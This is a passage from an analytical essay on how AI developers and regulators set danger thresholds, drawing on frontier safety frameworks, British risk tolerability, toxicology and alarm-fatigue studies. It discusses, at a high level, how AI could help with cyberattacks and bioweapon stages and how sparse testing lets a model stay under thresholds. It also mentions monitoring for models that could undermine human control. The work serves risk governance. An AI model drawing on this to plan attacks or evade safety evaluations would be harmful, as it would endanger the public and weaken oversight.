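OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, describe different kinds of danger. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, High includes helping a novice create a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. High also serves as a warning of Critical, though the warning may be short. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it announced that Astra had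 reached Critical.

Google's September 2025 framework pairs its "critical capability levels" with early-warning tests. Google sets each test's alert threshold low enough to catch a model that might reach the capability level before the next round of tests. Passing the threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the capability level. Google thought a revised model might reach it within a few months, and reported that it had sped up its work on safeguards. A single threshold at the capability level would not have required any action at that point.

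Anthropic's policy of May 2025 reversed the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that a new model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold if it wanted to keep its existing safeguards. That same month, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

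Such a rule causes more false alarms. In the worked example's imaginary index, danger begins at 100 and the standard error is 4 points. If a developer may keep its weaker safeguards only when the reading is below 92, a model at exactly 100 would keep them about 2% of the time. But a model at 94, which is still below the danger point, would get stronger safeguards it did not need 69% of the time. Whether the added protection justifies these false alarms depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Staged levels reduce that burden because the next level's safeguards are only moderately stronger.

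Early warnings can be cheap. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, begins with low-cost tests. It sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazard thresholds, so a small company doesn't have to pay for a full laboratory trial of a model that fails basic questions.

These policies change quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions that companies were using in November 2025, and at least three of the five it names are already out of date:

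- OpenAI's High and Critical levels remain in force, although the company has promised a revision.
- Google still uses capability levels, in a framework that it reissued in 2026. The alert thresholds described above come from the 2025 version.
- Anthropic has replaced the policy that contained the "sufficiently far below" rule.
- Meta's 2025 policy had three levels, which called for safeguards before release, no release, and a halt to development. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has taken its place, and adds loss of control to the earlier list of risks.

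### The tolerability of risk

British safety regulators have used a related design for decades. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, the inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, explain what level of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), and later applied the same approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

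The scheme has two lines, which the HSE expresses as a person's chance of dying from the activity in a given year.

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lower level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An activity above the upper limit must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the lower level, the regulator usually will not ask for further risk reduction. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The HSE treats all these figures as guidelines rather than exact legal limits.

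The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when a tunnel wall collapsed. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying every year, and new equipment would halve that chance for 20 years. The equipment would prevent half a death on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject equipment costing £1.5 million, but the factory would probably have to buy it, because it costs only one and a half times the benefit. The factory would not have to spend £50 million. The HSE has never fixed a single ratio, and expects operators to accept a higher one as the risk approaches the upper limit.

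The middle band is a graded response between two sharp lines. It addresses a weakness of ordinary staged levels, which formally hold a model that has just reached High to the same standard as one that has nearly reached Critical. Under ALARP, an operator in the middle of the band must still look for worthwhile improvements. This duty has some legal force, because an employer on trial for breaching it must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

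Copying the numbers for AI would be a mistake. The limits in the table cap the risk to each individual, and were designed for hazards that expose a limited number of people. If an AI system exposed all 69 million people in the UK to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would be at the upper limit for the public while causing about 6,900 deaths a year on average. The HSE has a separate, much stricter limit for large accidents. It considers the risk from a single major industrial activity intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An AI model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an accident would be at five times that limit.

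Estimating that chance at all is harder, because AI has no long record of failures. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that developers use risk figures to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. This seems sensible, since even a rough figure forces a company to say how much risk it is accepting. Britain has not set such figures for AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in regulation.

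### A common hazard scale

A recent US proposal would take the job of defining levels away from the companies. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, issued *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* on 17 November 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The document lists no author.

Kelly wants federal agencies to write a single scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do the work. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for implementing it. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access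 to the models and facilities, and would check the safeguards during development. Bank and nuclear regulators already station staff this way.

A common scale would let a customer or a foreign government compare two companies' models directly. At present, each company writes its own levels, tests its own models and decides whether they have reached a level. Even levels that look similar may not match. For example, OpenAI and Google measure a model's help to a wrongdoer against different baselines.

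The two American systems that Kelly takes as models, however, deal with hazards that are easier to classify. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, a building with 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 fell into the lowest category, and one with 900 grams moved up to the next. An inspector could determine the category with a scale and an inventory. Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, take more judgement. Laboratories consider how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what work they plan to do with it. But the microbe is usually known, and once experts have classified one such as Ebola, they don't need to do it again every few months.

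An AI scale would have to classify a new model each time, using tests that may themselves be out of date. Kelly's plan is also only an outline. It leaves out the number of levels, where the lines would fall and what each level would require, which are the points companies and experts disagree on. Six months may be enough to publish a scale, but a good one would need frequent revision.

### Crowded lines and empty levels

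Adding levels makes each error matter less but creates more lines to dispute. In the worked example, a model within one standard error of a line could easily fall on either side of it. With a single line at 100, that range covers models between 96 and 104. With five lines, from 92 to 108, it covers every model between 88 and 112, a range three times as wide. Each line triggers only a fifth of the full response, so a company has less to gain from any one dispute. But it could still dispute the level assigned to nearly every model it builds, and a regulator with a small staff may concede many of these disputes.

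Margins make the crowding worse. An 8-point margin before the line at 100 begins at 92, where the first of the five lines is, so a model would enter the warning zone for the third level as soon as it reached the first. For each warning to mean something distinct, the levels have to be at least a margin apart, which leaves room for three lines between 92 and 108 instead of five. More accurate tests would allow more levels, but current tests of dangerous capabilities are probably too crude to support many, and two or three well-separated levels may be about the most they allow.

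A level that doesn't change what anyone does only adds paperwork. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work.

The more serious weakness is at the highest levels, where companies have often described a danger without saying what they would do about it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the tests for its fourth safety level before it trained a model at the third, but by October 2024 it had removed that promise from its policy. When the company applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its policy described the next threshold for weapons but left the matching safeguards to a future update. Google's February 2025 framework proposed automated monitoring for models that begin to reason well enough to undermine human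 control, but only further research for the next level. OpenAI's framework does not list safeguards for Critical models.

Outside reviewers have found wider gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A score that low suggests that the policies' series of levels are less complete than they look, although many of the criteria don't concern levels, and AI companies might reasonably do some things differently from those other industries.

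Companies understandably leave the upper levels blank, because nobody knows exactly how a future model will be dangerous, and safeguards designed years ahead might be useless. A developer that waits can design safeguards for the model it actually has. But it will have to do so when the model is nearly ready and competitors are close behind, which is what rules written in advance were supposed to avoid.

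An undefined level can still have an effect if the rule specifies what happens until the level is defined. OpenAI's requirement to halt development at Critical makes its top level a sharp threshold in practice, with the largest response. Without such a halt, a company can reach an undefined level and carry on as before.

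## Does danger rise smoothly or in a jump? Evidence from toxicology

A threshold is easiest to defend if danger jumps at that point, and is partly arbitrary if danger rises steadily. Toxicologists have argued about the same problem for decades, because regulators have to decide how much of a chemical people may eat or breathe. A recent proposal for AI contains a mistake much like one of the oldest in toxicology.

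### How a dose limit is made

Toxicologists usually start with animals. They give groups of rats different daily doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which they see no harmful effect, the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". If this level is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting limit is 0.1 mg/kg a day.

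The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this figure a reference dose. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council review of the agency's methods, warns against reading it as a limit with a hundredfold buffer. The factors mostly correct for real differences, such as the greater sensitivity of humans, and those differences already use up much of the apparent buffer.

The more serious flaw is that "no observed effect" depends on the study's size and sensitivity. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a study of ten animals will see no cases 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a study of 50 will see none only 0.5% of the time. The smaller study is therefore far more likely to make a harmful dose look harmless, and the company that ran it gets a laxer limit. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for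 the European Food Safety Authority, confirms that studies with small groups or insensitive methods tend to produce higher no-effect levels.

The 2017 edition of that guidance, *Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, describes a study in which animals given 215 mg/kg weighed significantly less than untreated ones, while those given 76 mg/kg did not. The no-effect level was therefore 76 mg/kg, but the data could not rule out a weight loss of up to 4.7% at that dose.

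No-effect levels are also noisy. Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*, reviewed 461 pesticides and found 107 for which dogs seemed more sensitive than other species in the studies used to set the acceptable daily intake. For 83 of these, the no-effect levels differed by a factor of three or less, which they attributed to experimental variability.

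### Letting weak data tighten the limit

With the benchmark dose method, a weaker study tends to lead to a stricter limit. The toxicologist first chooses a small but meaningful effect, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals, then fits a curve to the results at every dose and reads off the dose that produces that effect, called the benchmark dose. Because this estimate is uncertain, the toxicologist also calculates a range around it and uses the lower end as the starting point for the limit. Weaker studies usually produce wider ranges, which makes that starting point lower.

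Suppose a large study and a small one both estimate the benchmark dose at 12 mg/kg, with a range of 9 to 16 in the large study and 3 to 40 in the small one. Dividing the lower ends of these ranges by 100 gives limits of 0.09 and 0.03 mg/kg. The company with the small study faces the stricter limit, and can usually relax it by paying for a better study.

The European authority has preferred this method since 2009, but Coja and colleagues still used no-effect levels to compare species in 2026.

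### Is there a safe dose at all?

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, the EPA assumes that no dose is entirely safe. Its linear no-threshold model draws a straight line from the lowest dose with a reasonably well-measured risk down to zero. If 1 mg/kg a day causes cancer in an extra 1% of people, then a thousandth of that dose causes it in an extra 1 in 100,000. The regulator still has to choose how much risk to accept, but the risk doesn't jump at the chosen dose. Halving any dose on this line halves the extra risk, which suits a graded response.

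Critics say the body repairs small amounts of damage, so low doses may do no harm. They point out that people in areas with high natural radiation do not have noticeably more cancer. That evidence is weak for the same reason as a study of ten rats. No realistic study could detect an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 for a disease that roughly 40% of people get anyway. Neither side can settle the matter by observing low doses directly, so using the straight line is partly a policy choice about which error to risk.

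The National Research Council's committee thought the EPA had divided chemicals too neatly by assuming that most causes of cancer have no threshold and nearly everything else has one. In the summary published by the National Academies Press, the committee objects that the reference dose draws a "bright line between possible harm and safety" without giving the risk on either side. Cutting people's exposure from ten times the reference dose to twice it may prevent a great deal of illness, but the reference dose gives regulators no way to estimate how much. The committee recommended redefining it as a dose with a stated risk, for example one at which regulators are 95% confident that fewer than 1 person in 1,000 will be harmed. Regulators could still use that dose as a limit.

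Calculating such a dose shows how uncertain the old cutoff was. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A unified probabilistic framework for dose–response assessment of human health effects*, estimated the dose at which 1% of people would suffer an effect of a given size. In their examples, the top of the 90% confidence range was 40 to 60 times the bottom.

### Many thresholds can make one smooth curve

Part of the committee's argument applies even if every person has a threshold. Hattis (1999) explains that the number of people a dose affects depends on how many people's thresholds it exceeds. The more those thresholds vary, the more gradually the number of people affected falls as the dose decreases.

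The committee's main example is fine particles in the air, which come mostly from burning fuel. One study it cites estimated that the most susceptible person in a thousand responds to less than 1% of the dose that affects a typical person. Everyone also breathes some particles already, so a little more pollution pushes a few people over their own limits. Most studies that looked for a threshold found that the death rate rose with pollution in an effectively straight line across the levels they observed.

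However, even when personal thresholds vary, the share of people affected may not rise in a straight line with dose. If thresholds follow a bell curve centred on a dose of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a dose of 80 affects about 2% of people, 90 affects 16%, 100 affects half and 110 affects 84%. The share affected rises without a jump, but it barely changes at low doses and climbs steeply around 100.

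Something similar probably happens with AI misuse. Each would-be attacker needs a certain amount of help, and a trained programmer needs less than a beginner. As models improve, they give more of these people enough help to succeed. Cybercrime involves millions of attempts by people with very different skills, so total harm should rise fairly smoothly even if each attacker goes abruptly from failing to succeeding. But very few people may attempt a biological attack, so there is less variation in skill to smooth the curve, and a single success could kill millions.

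### Ten steps that all have to work

Danger can also rise steeply because an attack with many necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. If an attack has ten such steps and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

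A model that improves from 80% to 95% success per step seems to have made ordinary progress, but its chance of completing the attack has risen more than fivefold. The curve is steep but has no jump, so the arithmetic doesn't determine where to set a threshold.

Real attacks complicate this because someone who can easily try again succeeds much sooner. At 80% per step, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps a hacker more than someone growing a virus, who may need weeks and scarce materials for each attempt.

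One hard step can also hold back the whole attack. Suppose nine steps improve from 80% to 95% success while the tenth, such as a delicate laboratory procedure, stays at 5%. The overall success rate rises only from 0.7% to 3%. If a laboratory robot then raises the hard step to 50%, the overall rate rises tenfold to 32%. In such a case, the lowest success rate among the steps is a better warning sign than the average.

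### Common thresholds for three companies

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to write minimum thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could share. One of the four works at the French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the red lines campaign. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over every type of attack. This total is then multiplied by 1 if the public can use the model, by 2 if the developer publishes the weights, and by less than 0.1 if only vetted customers can use it.

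For example, the paper assumes 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, with each successful attack causing $4 million of damage. A publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, might add 5,000 attempts. If 60% succeeded, they would cause $12 billion of damage. Across all types of attack, the damage comes to about $68 billion a year. Safeguards would have to prevent 98.5% of that damage to bring it below $1 billion. The paper takes this reference point from California's SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident.

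The researchers say that these inputs are mostly their own guesses, and they set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. They also get two very different values for the same success rate, 60% from a simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying estimates for the separate steps. The step estimates come from a different kind of attack, which may explain some of the gap. Multiplication also magnifies small errors. If an expert gives each of ten steps an 85% chance of success when the true chance is 90%, the estimate for the whole attack will be 20% instead of 35%.

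The paper proposes the following lines.

| Domain | Proposed line | Main evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | First full completion of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | How often each type of attack happens and succeeds, and how well safeguards keep attackers out |
| Biological weapons | None yet | A trusted test of the whole process, and estimates of how much AI helps at each stage |
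| Automated AI research | Progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months | Whether AI caused the acceleration, or something else such as more computing power |

The cyber line is the lowest of several. Higher lines would cover models that find new vulnerabilities by themselves and models that break into well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues chose the first completion as the line partly because the difference between none and some is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. Schelling made a similar argument about weapons. They also consider the first completion a real change in what models can do.

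The test results look like a jump only if one counts completions alone. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the attack in none of 15 attempts in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 in none of ten in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. But the average number of steps completed had been rising, from 11 to 16 to 22, so anyone who tracked it could have anticipated the first completion.

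The paper's harm estimates don't jump at the threshold either. They are about $50 billion a year for a model that never completes the attack, $56 billion for one that completes it two times in ten, and $68 billion for one that completes it six times in ten. Most of the estimated harm comes from simpler crimes, such as phishing, and is already present below the threshold. The researchers reply that the threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. That is fair, but it means expected harm doesn't determine where the threshold is set.

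This line also has the same flaw as the no-effect level, because a developer that runs fewer tests is more likely to stay under it. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. The paper tries to guard against luck by requiring the lower end of the confidence range to be above zero. This requirement adds nothing, because with the standard method the paper uses, a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero.

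Toxicologists would use the cautious end of the range, which here is the upper end. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, and 50 failures with a rate as high as 6%. A rule could require a developer to apply the safeguards unless it showed that the rate was below, say, 10%, which would take at least 29 attempts without a success. This would give the developer a reason to test more.

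The researchers could not set a line for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and find that existing tests focus on the stages that depend mostly on information. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but the physical stages are still hard, and Anthropic's trials of the whole process have given uncertain results. Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, so nobody can check the estimates against real cases, as insurers or police can with cybercrime. The proposed future line would require evidence that AI substantially raises the chance of success at the hardest stages, so better scores on planning alone would not be enough to cross it.

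The research line comes from the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which over a year would produce 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's is progress at five times the normal rate for several months. If "several" means three, that also produces 12 extra months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The paper adopts OpenAI's version and measures progress with an index that combines many AI tests. On Anthropic's figures, progress up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the earlier trend, well short of the fivefold line.

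A sharp threshold works badly in this case. Progress at 4.9 times the trend for a whole year would produce almost four years of extra progress without ever triggering the rule. A running total of extra progress would capture this, and the response could grow with the total.

### When steep harm favours a hard limit

*Prices vs. Quantities*, Martin Weitzman's comparison of charges and fixed limits, also gives an exact test of how much steepness matters. When reducing risk costs more than the regulator expected, a charge leaves too much risk, while a limit makes companies spend too much on reducing it.

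Let *b* be how quickly the damage from each extra unit of risk grows as risk rises. Let *c* be how quickly the cost of removing each extra unit grows as companies remove more. When both grow at a constant rate,

(loss from the charge) ÷ (loss from the limit) = (*b* ÷ *c*)²

where the loss is the shortfall from what a fully informed regulator could have achieved. If *b* is three times *c*, mistakes under the charge cost nine times as much as mistakes under the limit. If *b* is a third of *c*, they cost a ninth as much. Under the linear no-threshold model, every unit does the same damage, so *b* is zero and a correctly set charge causes no loss at all.

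The ten-step attack is closer to the other extreme. Raising the success rate of every step by one percentage point adds about 1.4 points to overall success if the starting rate is 80%, and more than 6 if it is 95%. When the rate per step is around 95% and many people could use the model, the case for a hard limit is strong unless the burden of safeguards rises even faster.

But a regulator can only use a steep section if it knows where the section is. Suppose danger jumps at a single point, equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 on the capability index. Within that range, each extra point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so expected harm rises in a straight line. The regulator then has much the same reason for a graded charge as it would if danger rose steadily. If better evidence narrowed the range to 98 to 102, a hard limit at 98 would make more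 sense.

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments faced this kind of straight-line risk when they didn't know the threshold. They contributed too little because each bore only a tenth of the expected loss. A charge could correct that if the company could pay it and money could make up for the harm. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and money couldn't make up for it. People who think no price could justify such a risk will want a limit even without a visible jump in danger.

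### The data that would settle it

Cyberattacks offer the best chance of an answer. Testers could run many models of gradually increasing ability through the same long attack, with the same computing budget, and record every step. If completions of the whole attack rise about as fast as the success rates of the individual steps would imply, the curve is steep but continuous. A sudden rise that the steps do not explain would be evidence of a real jump. Ten attempts per model are far too few. Testers would need about 435 per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one.

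They would also need to know what happens outside the laboratory. Police, insurers and companies could compare the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage they cause before and after a more capable model is released. The incident reports that SB 53 and the EU AI Act require may eventually help. Data on the attackers' skill would be especially useful, since it would show whether AI was gradually enabling less skilled people to carry out attacks or suddenly enabling a large group of them.

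For biology, researchers could measure how well people with and without AI complete each stage using harmless organisms. A 2024 RAND study compared whole attack plans and found that the AI models of the time made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. It could not show which stage was holding people back. Knowing this matters most if laboratory automation is about to make that stage easier.

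All of this takes time, even in toxicology, where the chemicals being studied stay the same. The EPA began assessing the solvent trichloroethylene in the 1980s and still had not finished when the National Research Council published its review in 2009. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on AI risk to the rapid pace of change. AI developers release new models every few months, so they will have to set thresholds long before anyone has measured how the danger rises.

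## What noisy readings do to those who must respond: evidence from alarm design

A developer that sets a threshold without knowing where danger begins will sometimes respond when nothing is wrong. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants have the same problem with their alarms. Their experience shows how many false alarms to accept and how those alarms affect the people who have to answer them.

### Where to set an alarm

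Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the quality of a test from the choice of alarm threshold. Suppose readings from safe cases follow a bell curve, and readings from dangerous cases follow the same curve shifted upwards. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the test's sensitivity, *d′*, which is larger for better tests. Moving the threshold does not change *d′* and only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

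The best place for the line depends on three other quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. At a given reading *x*, let *D(x)* be how often dangerous cases produce that reading and *S(x)* how often safe cases do. Staying silent at *x* has an expected cost of *p* × *D(x)* × *M*, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S(x)* × *F*. The alarm should therefore sound when

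*D(x)* ÷ *S(x)* ≥ ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*F* ÷ *M*).

The left side is how many times likelier the reading is when danger is present than when it is absent. The reading has to be more extreme to justify an alarm if danger is rare, but a weaker one is enough if misses are very harmful.

Suppose a test detects 90% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, and danger is present 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of them set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 safe cases, 495 also set it off. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are therefore real. The test is good, with a *d′* of about 2.9, but most of its alarms are false because safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

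The line isn't necessarily in the wrong place. Under the formula, this setting is the best one if a miss does about 58 times as much damage as a false alarm. Other costs call for other lines on the same test:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Dangers detected | Safe cases that set off the alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 46% | 0.1% | 79% |
| 58 times as much | 90% | 5% | 15% |
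| 1,000 times as much | 99% | 25% | 4% |

When a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm, the best alarm under this theory is wrong nearly every time it sounds. The best threshold also depends heavily on the base rate. Someone who thinks danger is present 10% of the time, and agrees with everything else in the middle row, should accept false alarms in about 20% of safe cases instead of 5%. Experts on AI risk disagree about the base rate by at least that much, so they would set different thresholds even if they all trusted the same test.

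All of this assumes that somebody responds to every alarm.

### What false alarms do to people

In 2010 a patient died at a prestigious American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that the death was contributed to by "alarm fatigue", in which staff stop noticing alarms because there are so many. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe the case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* and count the alarms in their own hospital at the University of California, San Francisco.

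Researchers recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. That percentage depends heavily on one patient, who produced 45% of the checked alarms because a weak signal in most of the recording channels caused monitor errors.

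Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. Hospital researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strong the link is and that there is no agreed way to measure fatigue.

Laboratory experiments give a clearer picture of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm that has often been false. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When the alarm turned red, they had five seconds to decide whether to send the container back for reworking. They earned points for correct decisions and lost the same number for wrong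 ones. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real, and students learned their group's figure before the main trials.

By the second block of 100 containers, students in the 10% group responded to about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

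Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. If 30% of alarms are real and ignoring a real alarm is as bad as obeying a false one, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for one who obeys them all. Ignoring them also left more time for the sums. Training people to be more diligent won't necessarily help if they have correctly learned from experience that most alarms are false.

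This can reverse the theory's advice. The most sensitive alarm in the table above detects 99% of dangers, but only 4% of its alarms are real. If staff answered 16% of those alarms, without being able to tell which were real, they would act on about 16% of the dangers. The least sensitive alarm detects only 46% of dangers, but 79% of its alarms are real. Staff would therefore probably answer nearly all of them and act on almost 46% of the dangers, close to three times as many as with the most sensitive alarm.

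Students behaved very differently once they could check. In a second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues let them open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums. Even in the 10% group, most students checked nearly every alarm and nobody ignored almost all of them. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Checking reduced work on the other task. In the three groups with the most false alarms, students placed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 when they could not check. A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, which changed little. A fourth added another task, and the heavier workload affected how much checking helped.

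False alarms do not always reduce protection. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert with as many misses as false alarms, and another 12 had one with four false alarms for every miss. The second group was sometimes slower to respond, but it distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much better and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement in detection. About 70% of the second group's alerts were real, and the researchers warn against assuming that the benefit would survive when most alerts are false. The evidence from driving is mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found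 that drivers obeyed warnings less when false alarms were common, while others found no difference.

### When extra levels help

If people ignore an alarm because it is usually false, one remedy is to tell them how likely each alarm is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), with only four participants. The participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or from noise, and a computer indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that these graded alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to the mental load, but the benefit appeared only when the tracking task was hard. Bustamante and Bliss also found the clearest benefit under a heavy workload in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (2005).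 People with graded alarms responded less often overall, but were more likely to respond when an alarm was real.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with different numbers of warning levels. They used the same simulated plant, this time with 44 students who had no way to check whether an alert was correct. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every version of the alarm flagged the same 68 containers, of which 43% were faulty. One version showed red for all 68. A second showed red for the 16 most likely to be faulty and yellow for the other 52. A third split those 52 into 18 amber alerts, half of them for faulty containers, and 34 yellow alerts, 18% of them for faulty containers.

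Students with the single red alarm responded to 38 of the 68 alerts. With two colours, they responded to all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. With three, they responded to all the red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and just one of the 34 yellow ones. If they chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the results would have been roughly these:

| Colours | Alerts answered, of 68 | Faulty containers caught, of 30 | Unnecessary repairs |
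|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Yellow and red | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Yellow, amber and red | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The extra colours more than halved the unnecessary repairs but did much less to reduce misses. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of faulty containers that students let through, though a difference of two to four containers would have been hard to detect with so few people. The effect on misses matters a great deal for AI triggers, because a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

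Students with three colours had also treated yellow almost as if it were green. They may have been treating the levels as a single alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested that explanation with 60 students by adding a fourth version, which had one red alarm with its threshold at the boundary between yellow and amber, so 69% of its alarms were real. Everyone in that group responded to every alarm, and the group missed the fewest faulty containers, even though its alarm stayed silent for more of them. Three colours still led to better decisions than the usual early red alarm, but two colours did not improve decisions significantly.

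This is probably the best experimental evidence for a single sharp threshold over staged levels, but the result depends on how bad each kind of error is. A miss and an unnecessary repair carried the same penalty, so the students had little reason to act on an alert with an 18% chance of being real. If one faulty container in a thousand could have destroyed the plant, ignoring the yellow alerts would have been reckless. The students also had the same choice at every colour, to repair or not. Staged levels are more useful when each level calls for a different response, such as a quick check at yellow and a repair at red.

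Adding more levels soon stops helping. *The more the better?* reports that people made more correct decisions with four or five stages, counting green as one, than with three, but that five were no better than four. Wickens and Colcombe found that adding an amber level to the pilots' alert brought no benefit and did some harm. In their first experiment, steering errors were about 7% larger with amber. However, their amber signal marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, distances on either side of the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass, so it may have given the pilots little information they could use.

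### Stopping an alarm from flickering

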